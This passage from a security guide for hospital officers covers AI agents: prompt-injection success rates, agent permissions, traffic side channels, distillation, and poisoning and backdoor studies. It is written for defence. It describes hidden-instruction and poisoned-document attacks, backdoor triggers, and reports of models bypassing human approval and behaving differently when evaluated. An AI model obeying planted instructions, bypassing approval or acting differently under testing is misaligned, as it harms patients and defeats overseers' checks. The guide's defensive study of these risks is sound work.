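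The results were far worse when the attacker could practice. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 programming scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. One version of this attacker succeeded in 2.68 percent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and a stronger version succeeded in 90.93 percent. The stronger version succeeded in 56.87 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1, or 12.80 percent when the model had "probes," which check incoming text for hidden instructions. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup, and they risk detection with each attempt.

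In the Fable 5.1 test without probes, all the successful attacks hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after another safeguard had passed it the request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Before signing a contract, the CISO should ask which model answers when the chosen one doesn't. The CISO should also ask for current figures, because Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

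The most encouraging results are for agents that browse the web. With safeguards checking both the incoming text and the outgoing actions, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 scenarios. Attacks could still succeed 2 percent of the time in new scenarios, and the hospital's assistant would have these safeguards only if its supplier offered them or the hospital's engineers built something similar.

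### What repeated attempts do

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of the results of the others, then *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. An attacker who tries 300 times with a 1 percent chance each time has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

If a model is ten times as resistant, with *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds falls to 26 percent. At 3,000 attempts, it is back to 95 percent. An attacker could plausibly make that many, since the one who copied the urgency model typed 5,000 complaints.

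Real attempts are rarely independent. Several published tests report attack success rates after one attempt and after many, so readers can check the formula against them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives both rates for strong attacks on that model, and VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through the screen. Anthropic's July 2026 report includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

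| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic, July) | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September) | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

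The formula gives a higher figure in every row, although rounding could explain the last one. An attack that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again, because some scenarios are much harder than others. In an extreme case, one hidden instruction in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one at random has a 1 percent chance of success, no matter how many times they send it.

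The formula can also give too low an estimate, because attackers who learn from the assistant's replies may do much better on their 200th attempt than on their first.

Attempts can also succeed or fail together. Suppose 300 heart patients attach the form, and its hidden instruction has a 1 percent chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the hospital should expect to lose about three appointments, which staff could restore by phone. But if the instruction works on this assistant either every time or never, there is a 1 percent chance that all 300 patients lose their appointments and a 99 percent chance that none do. The average loss is three appointments in both cases. A cap on cancellations per hour does little in the first case but helps a great deal in the second.

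### Whether to let agents act at all

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies sort the risks into five categories.

| Risk | What can go wrong | Example at the hospital |
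|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | The assistant can open any patient's record |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure, or software checks permissions only once, at startup | A permission from the trial period still works a year later |
| Behavior | An agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way, or an attacker misleads it | The assistant shortens the waiting list by canceling appointments |
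| Structural | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | The assistant writes a false allergy into a record, and the dose checker relies on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | The log shows a cancellation but not the form that led to it |

Their main advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, including eliminating a repetitive task. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organizations to prioritize resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

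On a literal reading, the hospital should switch its assistant off, because the assistant reads sensitive medical records and helps decide how long patients wait.

Many companies give AI agents much more freedom than the agencies advise. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70 percent of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 percent can audit every agent action. If the same organizations answered both questions, at least 21 percent let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything those agents do.

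One good argument for wider use is that caution has drawbacks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that US government agencies could gain "enormous value" from agents but hold back because of a risk-averse culture and fears about security. At the hospital, the alternative to the assistant is a phone line with a long queue, and patients can get sicker while they wait. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) describes security leaders trying to rein in agents that have too many privileges, which suggests that many of them see the choice as how much to let agents do.

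Another argument is that defenses have improved. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, now relies by default on automatic checks of incoming text and outgoing actions. According to a NIST notice (Federal Register, 2026), organizations have begun using older methods, such as limiting privileges, alongside newer ones, such as training models to rank some instructions above others.

Zorz's figures show that 70 percent of organizations do this, but not how many of them came to harm, so they don't establish that it is safe. Still, the agencies' advice is hard to apply as written, because whether a task is low-risk depends partly on how the organization sets it up. Moving an appointment is low-risk if the patient gets a text message and can undo the change, but it may be high-risk if the patient isn't told and can't undo it. The hospital can reasonably keep the assistant if it removes the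 assistant's dangerous permissions, including permission to decide on its own that someone with chest pain can wait.

### What an officer can require

The CIO's engineers would operate most of the protections below, and the CISO's staff would check them.

An agent needs its own identity. If an agent logs in with the phone staff's account, nobody can tell a hijacked agent from a receptionist, or block one without blocking the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing access to any agent not in it. The main burden is upkeep, since somebody has to create each account and close it when the project ends. A separate identity doesn't stop a manipulated agent, whose actions appear in the log under a valid name. It also loses its value if two agents share keys or a thief copies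 them.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This probably does the most good for the money, because David C equates the worst result of an injection with giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. It takes engineers' time and makes the system less convenient. For example, a mother asking about her child's appointment may be refused until someone writes a rule for parents. Least privilege usually fails gradually, because each refusal gives someone a reason to add a permission and hardly anyone asks to remove one. The head of outpatient services should approve each addition, and the CISO's staff should review the full list every quarter. The software should also check permissions at each request, since an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

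Credentials should expire quickly. The attackers who broke into Drift stole digital keys, and a key that expires after 15 minutes is of little use to a thief the next day. However, short-lived keys make the assistant dependent on the service that issues new ones, so it stops working if that service fails. They also don't help against a hidden instruction, which takes effect within seconds, or against a thief who also steals the means of renewing the keys.

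**Separating reading from acting.** David C relays a rule from an online discussion between two programmers: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads a patient's message may do whatever the patient may do. Anyone could have written a downloaded form, so a model that reads one shouldn't be able to take any action.

The hospital can achieve this with two components, which the six agencies call a "Reader" and an "Actuator." The reader is a model that processes the attachment but has no tools and no access to records. It fills in a short form with the type of document, its date and the clinic that sent it. The actuator can change bookings but receives only the short form. The fields have to be narrow, such as a date or a choice from a list, because a box for "other comments" would let the hidden instruction through. Narrow fields lose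 information, such as a doctor's remark that the patient is terrified of needles. Running a second model also costs money and adds a few seconds per message. When the separation works, it keeps instructions in the document from reaching the actuator, but false information can still get through, because a manipulated reader can enter the wrong date or clinic.

Ordinary code outside the model can enforce fixed limits regardless of the model's output. For example, it can refuse to cancel more than one appointment per patient per day. The head of outpatient services and the doctors would choose the limits, and the engineers would write them into the scheduling system. These limits take little computation, and manipulating the model doesn't change them. However, they will block some legitimate requests, such as one from a patient who is leaving town and wants to cancel three visits. They also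 can't prevent harm from actions the limits allow. If there is an hourly cap on cancellations, an attacker may trigger it on purpose so that real patients can't cancel.

Limiting the actions an AI system can take is a much stronger defense than blocking incoming text that contains suspicious phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase the instruction. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

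**Human approval.** The six agencies want a person to approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to undo, and they want the designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. The software has to block these actions until a person approves them, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass human approval.

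The head of outpatient services accepted the assistant's residual risk partly on the condition that a nurse would confirm every cancellation. If patients cancel 150 appointments a day and each check takes two minutes, the checks take five hours of nursing time a day. Nearly all the cancellations are genuine, so after a few weeks the nurse will probably approve them without looking closely.

The nurse may also lack the information needed to judge a request. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users tend to see only an agent's final reply, and that the full record of its actions is too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. If the assistant writes the explanation on the approval screen, an attacker who controls the assistant also controls that explanation. Ordinary software should instead build the screen from the action itself, for example "Cancel cardiology visit, March 3;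 requested after reading an attachment." It is better to send the nurse fewer requests, each with the right facts, than 150 a day.

Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval. The scheduling system could hold a canceled slot for 24 hours before offering it to anyone else, so a patient who gets an unexpected cancellation text can reclaim the appointment. Some slots will stay empty as a result, especially when people cancel the day before. Outpatient staff would manage the holds with software from the CIO's engineers. This approach can't reverse the disclosure of a record, and it comes too late for a patient who has read that their chest pain is probably indigestion and decided not to seek care.

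### Three permissions that shouldn't meet

Officers who can't review every detail of a design can still check that no unsupervised agent combines untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to act on the outside world. With all three, an attacker can use the untrusted input to instruct the agent to send the sensitive data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Anthropic warns more broadly that any agent that can both read private data and act on a user's behalf is exposed.

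The hospital's visitor chatbot reads messages from strangers but has no access to patient data. A tool that summarizes outside letters for a doctor handles both untrusted input and sensitive data, but the hospital can block it from sending anything or changing any record. The patient assistant reads untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can take actions, so a person or a fixed check has to approve those actions before they take effect.

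The rule also applies to chains of agents. If one agent reads strangers' letters and another treats its summaries as trusted input and sends emails, the two together have the combination that neither has alone.

The rule also misses some dangers to patients. A hostile leaflet about heartburn can harm a patient even if the assistant has no access to sensitive data and can only reply to the person who asked. An officer who applied the rule only to data leaks could approve an assistant that gives deadly advice.

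### The assistant's permissions, before and after

The hospital's engineers originally gave the assistant one account and one model for everything. The table shows how they could redesign it.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Shares an account with the phone staff's booking software | Separate accounts for the reader and the actuator |
| Credentials | A key that lasts a year | A new key for each conversation, which expires after 15 minutes |
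| Records | Any patient's full record | The signed-in patient's appointments and the few other fields the assistant needs |
| Attachments | The model that can change bookings reads them | The reader turns them into a short form, and a nurse sees the original if needed |
| New bookings | The patient confirms a proposal that the model wrote | The patient confirms a date and clinic that the scheduling system displays |
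| Cancellations | Take effect at once | The patient confirms by text message, and the system holds the slot for 24 hours |
| Cancellations in cardiology, cancer care and surgery | Take effect at once | A nurse also confirms them |
| Hospital-wide limit | None | The system stops accepting cancellations from the assistant after 40 in an hour and alerts the security officer on duty |
| Replies about dangerous symptoms | The model writes them | Software looks for listed symptoms in the patient's own message, shows fixed advice that doctors wrote, and sends the message to a nurse |

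If 20 of the 150 daily cancellations are in those three departments, the nurse's checks take 40 minutes instead of five hours. The head of outpatient services would have to accept the risk again, since they first accepted it on the assumption that a nurse would check every cancellation.

The form with the instruction hidden in white letters can now do much less harm. The reader may still follow the instruction, but it has no booking tool, so at worst it fills in the short form wrongly. If that somehow leads to a request to cancel, the patient gets a text message about a cancellation they never asked for, and a nurse also sees the request because the visit is in cardiology. If 300 patients attach the form in one afternoon, the hourly limit also applies.

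The heartburn leaflet is harder to make harmless. When a patient writes "chest pain," the software shows the doctors' advice and alerts a nurse, whatever the leaflet contains. But if a patient writes "it feels like someone is sitting on me," which isn't on the list, the model writes the reply. It receives only the reader's short form, not the leaflet, so the hidden instruction shouldn't reach it unless the patient copies the leaflet's text into the message to ask whether it's true. The model would then treat the attacker's words as the patient's own.

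## Protecting training data, model weights and private queries

Even when an assistant's actions are limited, attackers can still listen to its traffic, copy its models or corrupt the data it relies on. Protecting against them means deciding who can see, change and copy the traffic, models and data, and how long each must stay secret.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

The hospital encrypts patients' conversations with the assistant, but encryption doesn't hide how long each message is. With the usual methods, an encrypted message is longer than the original by a small, fixed amount. Most chatbots also "stream" their replies, sending a word or so at a time so that the user can start reading sooner. An eavesdropper can see the size and timing of each piece, and replies about the same topic tend to have similar patterns.

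In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this on 28 models. They asked each model 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated them many times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone. For 17 of the models, the software scored above 98 out of 100.

An eavesdropper monitoring a whole city has a harder task, because very few people ask about the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they estimated the software could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

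That estimate is fragile because each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, judging by the published figures. At the projected odds, a single false alarm among them would mean about four false alarms for every target conversation, and more than 95 percent of the flagged conversations would be innocent. McDonald and Bar Or also advise interpreting the projection conservatively. But those odds don't apply to an eavesdropper who cares about one person. For example, an employer who runs the office Wi-Fi and suspects that an employee is pregnant has only a few conversations to sort.

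They also tried three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect.

| Defense | Attack's score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each piece of the reply | 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | The reply appears in small jumps |
| Mixing in fake pieces | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

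OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed protections by November 2025, while some other providers declined to. Microsoft judged in *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post on the same research, that the random text on its Azure service made the attack no longer a practical risk. But *NetEcho* (2025) reports an attack that recovered both sides of conversations with an average success rate of 95 percent, and found that existing defenses at seven services failed to prevent leaks. Microsoft tested its own product against its own attack, so an officer shouldn't assume that the defense also works against newer attacks.

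In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models. Their software sorted requests into six categories with 76.7 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing. The software also identified what task a group of agents was doing with up to 90.7 percent accuracy. However, they used small open models, and the attacker knew every possible category in advance.

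The hospital's CIO can turn streaming off, though patients will wait a few seconds longer for the first word. An eavesdropper would still see each reply's total length and could recognize the doctors' fixed advice about chest pain, which is always the same length. To prevent this, engineers can pad every reply to the same size, say 8 kilobytes. At 10,000 replies a day, that is 80 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to send. The fixed advice would still arrive faster than a reply the model has to write, so the software should also delay it by a few seconds. The CISO should ask the supplier what it does to prevent these leaks on its own connections.

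### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper can also store encrypted traffic and read it later if someone finds a way to break the encryption. This became a more pressing concern in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

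Government warnings three days earlier had been harder to interpret. The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), but a joint notice from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent, though the companies still recommend moving to the new standards faster. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had originally planned to take several years.

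Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the affected methods, so an officer can't replace only those. But the companies say that the new standards don't share the weaknesses, which suggests that the problem is in the methods those standards replace. Computers mainly use these older methods to agree on a secret key and to create digital signatures. The CIO needs a list of every place where the hospital uses them, including the website, the link to the language model's supplier, connections between clinics, and the signatures on software updates. For each, the list should give the method, the owner, how long the data must stay secret, and when the supplier will switch to the new standards.

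A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps decide which encryption to replace first. If data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years and an attack becomes practical in *z* years, the hospital has a problem when *x* + *y* > *z*. A patient's psychiatric history may need to stay secret for 50 years. If the replacement takes two, the hospital is safe only if no practical attack appears for 52 years, and nobody can promise that. Next week's clinic schedule can wait because it needs to stay secret only briefly. The CISO should therefore put the patients' connections first. Replacing their encryption will not protect anything an eavesdropper has already recorded.

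Some old scanners and infusion pumps probably can't run the new methods, so the CIO will have to isolate or replace them. The CIO should also avoid buying anything just because it is labeled "post-quantum." In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but it is a good reason to choose NIST's finished standards and equipment whose encryption can be changed by a software update.

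### What an attacker can learn by asking

Language models memorize some of their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes output text from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 passages word for word.

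Models are much more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with only one. Removing duplicates before training is therefore an easy defense. At the hospital, it would help protect a patient who pastes the same paragraph about an old abortion into every message.

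The urgency model can't reproduce its training data because it returns only a rating. At worst, someone who already has a patient's message could work out whether it was used to train the model. The danger would be far greater if the hospital trained a text-generating model on patients' records.

A stronger defense is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. For any two sets of training data, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *S*, the strictest version of the rule is

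Pr[training on *D* gives a result in *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[training on *D′* gives a result in *S*]

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a message was in the training data. With *ε* = 1, studying the model can raise that to at most 73 percent. With *ε* = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent. A CISO whose supplier advertises differential privacy should ask what *ε* is and whether the guarantee covers a single message or all of a patient's messages. If a patient sent ten messages, a guarantee of *ε* = 1 per message weakens to *ε* = 10 for the patient.

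Differential privacy adds random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate, especially on rare cases, such as emergencies in a model that rates urgency.

### Copying a model's abilities

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but competitors can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, far fewer than the 5,000 complaints that the hospital's attacker typed from a single account. A per-account limit that caught the hospital's attacker could easily have missed most of these accounts.

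Later figures are larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news story, attributes 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and describes how they spread requests across cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions so that no single provider sees the whole campaign.

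OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain the hidden reasoning its models produce before answering. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse.

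Developers can check customers' identities, limit requests, close suspicious accounts and hide the models' reasoning. These measures also burden honest customers to some extent. For example, seeing the reasoning might have helped the hospital find out why the assistant gave a bad reply.

The hospital's main concern is that an attacker could copy its urgency model and use the copy to practice evasion. It can show patients a category such as "today" or "this week" without the numerical score, because exact scores give an attacker more information for training a copy. It can also limit each account to 20 automatic ratings a week. Collecting 5,000 ratings would then take one account almost five years, though 30 accounts could do it in about eight weeks. A nurse should handle anyone who goes over the limit, since some will be very sick patients rather than attackers.

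### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the field's earlier assumption that poisoning a model requires control of some percentage of its training data. For a large model, even 0.1 percent is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, so that they would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

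The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data, about 600 times less than the 0.1 percent that earlier researchers had assumed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in a later stage of training called fine-tuning, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

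The result is alarming but narrow. The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish, a nuisance that a hospital would notice. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor they tested, which switched the model from English to German. An attacker also has to get the 250 documents past the developer's filters.

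Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted documents in the pretraining data stating as routine fact that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a program from a web address. They then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily appear in an employee's ordinary request. In 92.7 percent of the test tasks, the largest model gave the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Without the trigger it behaved normally, and it scored about as well as a clean model on ability tests, so a buyer's ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor.

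That attack needed far more than 250 documents. It used roughly 500,000, or 0.1 percent of the training data. An attack with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, tested in a single training run, worked on 1.4 percent of tasks. Planting a harmful action that survives later training therefore seems much harder than planting gibberish, though attackers may find more efficient methods.

Studies disagree about whether larger models are at more risk. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 92.7 percent for the largest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted opinions through public discussion pages. After fine-tuning, larger models kept under 15 percent of the effect, compared with about 40 percent for the smallest. However, they measured a general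 preference that needed no trigger, and their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Neither study included a model as large as the one the hospital rents.

Filtering the data may not help much. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) took a model with a hidden bias, such as one in favor of the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every visible reference to the country, but other models trained on the answers still picked up the bias. None of the 11 data defenses they tested reliably stopped this, including a filter given an exact description of the attack. The attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples, so the 250-document result doesn't apply to every attack. The hospital should be careful about buying practice messages that somebody else's model wrote.

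Customers cannot inspect the training data of a model they rent. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defense. The hospital already does this when its scheduling system blocks a cancellation.

### Controlling who may change the data

The hospital has much more control over its own training data. Its provenance records already list each message's source and rater. They should also include the dates, any later changes and a hash, a short code computed from the message and its rating. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so anyone can check whether the data still matches what the hospital approved.

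The CISO decides who may change the training data. A sensible rule is that one person proposes a change, another approves it, and the training software rejects any file whose hash isn't on the approved list. The list has to be stored where the people who edit the data can't access it, or an attacker with an editor's password could change both the data and the list.

If an attacker steals a nurse's account and uses it to submit false ratings, the records of those ratings will still show nothing wrong. But once the hospital discovers the theft, it can use the records to find which ratings to throw out.

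The assistant also searches a store of about 1,200 documents, such as leaflets and clinic instructions. When a patient asks a question, software finds the few passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the text that the language model reads. The store is easier to poison than training data because a new document takes effect immediately. An attacker has to write a document that resembles the expected question and contains a false answer. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents per question. If the software retrieves five passages and the attacker wrote all of them, the model receives no other passages that could contradict them.

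A planted document can do harm even if it contains no instructions to the model. If a leaflet gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner, the model can repeat that dose while working exactly as the hospital intended. A named doctor or pharmacist therefore has to approve each document, and text from patients' attachments should never enter the store.

### How well to guard the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, describes five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last.

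| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

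They judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Outsiders can place the leading developers on this scale only roughly from their public statements. In 2025, Anthropic said its protections for Claude Opus 4 should stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That is close to level 3, except that it leaves out sophisticated insiders. The same year, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but a recommendation doesn't show which level a company has reached. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models but didn't give a level. These statements don't show whether any of the three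 companies has reached level 4.

In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority. Gekker and colleagues argue that no company can handle threats from states on its own. Some of the team work for a company that sells security services to AI developers, but their conclusion fits RAND's.

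A developer's CISO therefore has to plan for bribed employees, tampered hardware and attackers who will wait for years. The CISO can keep fewer copies of the weights and let fewer people reach them, but this slows research. Because the weights are a large file, the CISO can also slow theft by limiting how much data the servers that hold them can send out. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is a gigabyte a day, smuggling the whole file out takes almost three years.

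California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

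The hospital's CISO has an easier job. The supplier is responsible for the rented model's weights, and the hospital mainly has to protect the keys to its account. The hospital's own urgency model might fit in an email attachment, so a limit on outgoing data won't protect it. Level 2 would probably be enough if the hospital had only that model to protect. But criminal groups want patients' records, so servers that hold both the records and the model need to withstand level 3 attackers.

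### The hospital's choices

| What to protect | Main danger | Protections | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message logs | Theft of what patients wrote | Delete the full text after 90 days; keep the decryption key on a separate system; require two people to open a conversation | CISO, after consulting the privacy official | Slower investigations |
| Document store | False medical information | A named clinician approves each document; a second person publishes it; each approval expires after a year | Chief medical officer for content, CISO for access | About 200 hours of clinicians' time a year |
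| Urgency model | Poisoning, copying and leaks about patients | Provenance records and hashes; no duplicates or names in the training data; categories instead of scores; 20 ratings a week per account | Head of data science for the data, CISO for access and limits | More work before each training run, and more messages for nurses |

If patients send 2,000 messages a day, a thief who copies the logs gets 180,000 messages under the 90-day rule, compared with 730,000 if the hospital keeps them for a year. Ninety days is still longer than the two months the attacker spent collecting urgency ratings. Requiring two people to open a conversation could delay an urgent investigation at night, so the CISO should let the security officer on duty open one alone and have someone else review it the next morning.

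The 200 hours assume ten minutes for each of the 1,200 documents. If clinicians can't spare that, the hospital should remove documents until they can, starting with those that nobody has opened in a year.

The hardest choice is whether to train the urgency model with differential privacy. The privacy official may want it because the training data is some of the hospital's most sensitive. But the model returns only a category, so it can leak little about any patient, and the noise that differential privacy adds might make it miss a rare emergency. The data scientists can train the model both ways and compare the results on messages that nurses rated as emergencies. Unless the private version catches just as many, the hospital should use the ordinary one and keep the weights on its own servers.

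## Testing the system by attacking it before release

The hospital has redesigned the assistant's permissions and restricted who can change its data, but nobody knows yet how well these protections would withstand a determined attacker. The CISO is responsible for finding out, because the head of outpatient services needs to know before accepting the remaining risk again. A red team attacks a copy of the assistant, and the officers use the results to decide whether to release it.

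### What to put in the brief

The red team's brief should start with the outcomes the hospital won't accept. If it asks only for "weaknesses," the team may spend a week getting the assistant to swear, which is easy and looks alarming in a report. Chang and colleagues list 19 goals an attacker might have and suggest choosing among them by asking which operations and data matter most, how much risk is acceptable, which threats are common in the industry and what the law requires. Much of the hospital's list of unacceptable outcomes comes from the chief medical officer's rules on unsafe replies.

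The brief also specifies the attacker's level of access and effort. Anyone with a patient account could attack the assistant, so the testers get accounts. They should also get the design documents, including the list of symptoms that trigger the doctors' fixed advice. A real attacker could work out much of this over several months, but the testers may have only a week.

The red team should attack the whole assistant, including the software around the language model, because harm depends on more than whether the model follows hidden instructions. A model that follows one hidden instruction in ten may do no harm if patients get a text message about a cancellation and refuse it. The model can also repeat a wrong dose from a planted leaflet, even if it resists every hidden instruction. Repeating some attacks with one protection turned off shows whether that protection was helping to stop them.

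The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes hurt nobody. They also warn that agents may change their behavior during an evaluation. The invented patients should therefore have believable names and histories, because a record for "Test Patient 7" could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The CISO also needs the supplier's permission to attack its model, or the supplier may suspend the hospital's account.

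Nurses then rank the results by how much harm each could cause. Fifty attacks that make the assistant write strange sentences matter less than one that delays treatment for a heart attack. The engineers repair what they can, the red team attacks again, and the head of outpatient services signs to accept the remaining risk.

### How this differs from a penetration test

Most security departments already commission penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a network or an application. If they get in through an unpatched server, the same attack usually keeps working until someone installs the patch.

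The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that an AI agent may respond differently to identical prompts, partly because of randomness in its language model. An attack that fails once may work on a later try, so testers have to repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds.

Harm can also occur without a break-in, so a penetration test might find nothing wrong with an assistant that relies on the heartburn leaflet. A passing result can also become invalid without warning when the supplier updates the model, even if the hospital changes nothing.

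The hospital still needs the penetration test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* points out that adding a language model to an application does not remove any of its older weaknesses. Cobalt sells penetration tests, but the point is clearly true.

### What a clean result shows

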